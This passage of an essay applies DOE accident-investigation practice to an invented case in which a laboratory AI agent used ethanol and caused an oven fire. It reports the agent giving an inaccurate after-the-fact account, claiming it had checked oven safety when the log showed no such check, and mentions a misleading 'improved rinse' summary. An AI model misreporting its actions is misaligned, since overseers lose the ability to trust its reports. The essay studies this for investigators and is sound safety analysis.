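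The standard separates three kinds of error because they need different remedies. A skill-based error is a slip during a familiar task. A rule-based error is the use of a rule that does not fit the situation. A knowledge-based error is a misunderstanding of a situation that is new to the person. Retraining does little for an expert who slipped, because the expert already knew what to do. Hobbs lists revised procedures, retraining and closer supervision as the most common corrective actions, and suggests organizations may choose them because they don't really know what to fix.

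For an agent, the equivalents would be to edit the prompt, change the model and add an approval step. Each might help after the oven fire. But adding "never put ethanol in the oven" to the prompt would still let the agent try acetone, and an approval step would help little if the summary shown to the approver still read "improved rinse".

The categories fit agents only loosely. The agent's choice of ethanol resembles a rule-based error, since ethanol often removes water spots and "approved for this robot" was usually a safe test. It is much less clear whether a model can have anything like a slip of attention. The standard's human performance codes were written for people, so a laboratory should record what the agent did without forcing it into one of those codes.

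Under the standard, investigators who find a fault in a design or a piece of equipment should also look for the human errors that produced the fault or left it undiscovered. This part of the standard is easy to apply to an agent. Investigators would look for errors by the people who chose the model, wrote the permit check and decided what the reviewer would see.

Sometimes the model is defective. If the new version had chosen ethanol in 19 of 20 replays and the old one in none, the developer would have a defect to correct. The laboratory would still have to explain why its own tests hadn't caught the defect before it let the new version operate an oven. Investigators can also go too far and trace every accident to "management" or "culture", which nobody can act on. They can reasonably stop at a cause that a named person has the authority to correct and whose correction would prevent a similar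 accident.

### The agent's account as testimony

Investigators should ask the agent why it chose ethanol, because its answer may point them to a document or tool call they would otherwise overlook. But the agent writes that answer after the accident, so it may be a plausible reconstruction rather than a record of what produced the choice.

In the invented case, the agent writes that it confirmed ethanol was safe for the oven. The tool log shows a lookup of whether the robot could dispense ethanol, but none about the oven. Investigators who accepted the agent's account would look for an error in the oven's data sheet. With the log, they can ask the more useful question of why the agent could start the oven without any check of what was on the parts.

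Questions in a new conversation have a different weakness, because the answers are evidence only of what the model can do. Like the Duke model with its physics questions, a model may correctly explain the dangers of ethanol on Wednesday without having considered them on Tuesday.

DOE's boards already treat people's accounts with similar care. They interview witnesses, but they also examine the scene and the documents and run engineering tests. At SLAC, this approach corrected the laboratory's first account of the accident. An agent asked a leading question such as "Why did you ignore the fire risk?" may apologize for something that never happened. Investigators can ask several copies of the saved session neutral questions and compare the answers. Agreement between the copies is weak evidence, because they all run on the same model. Each factual statement still has to match a log, a sensor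 reading or a physical trace.

### Warning other laboratories that use the same model

DOE's revised order on operating experience requires a site to submit a lesson to the DOE-wide database if it is relevant elsewhere and could help prevent an incident, improve performance or save money. A lesson from an accident involving a widely used model would almost always qualify. Headquarters can also issue a notice that calls on affected sites to review a potentially significant safety issue and act on it. The Deputy Secretary issues the most serious notices, which require a formal reply on what each programme has done.

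The order also has a special form for counterfeit and defective parts, which may be the best existing template for reporting a flawed agent. A bad batch of bolts and a flawed model both reach many sites before anyone notices, and each site needs to know whether it has the defective item. The order's list of recipients does not include AI developers or university laboratories, so someone at DOE would have to warn them separately.

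Waiting for the final report would take too long. DOE's enforcement letter on the Oak Ridge accident came more than 15 months after the vial burst, and an agent running one batch a night would complete over 450 batches at each site in that time. A first notice could go out within days, with only the facts and a temporary restriction, such as "no change of solvent without a person's approval". It should leave out guesses about the cause, because a wrong guess could lead other sites to correct the wrong thing.

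Later, the Office of Nuclear Energy's order calls for extent-of-condition reviews, in which other sites look for the same problem in their own work. After the oven fire, searching only for the model's version number would be too narrow, since the old version chose ethanol too. Sites should also look for permit checks that use a list for the whole robot. The most useful attachment to the notice would be the replay, which consists of the saved prompts, the simulated robot and the expected refusal. Each laboratory could run it overnight on its own system, whichever model it uses, to find out whether its software would allow the ethanol.
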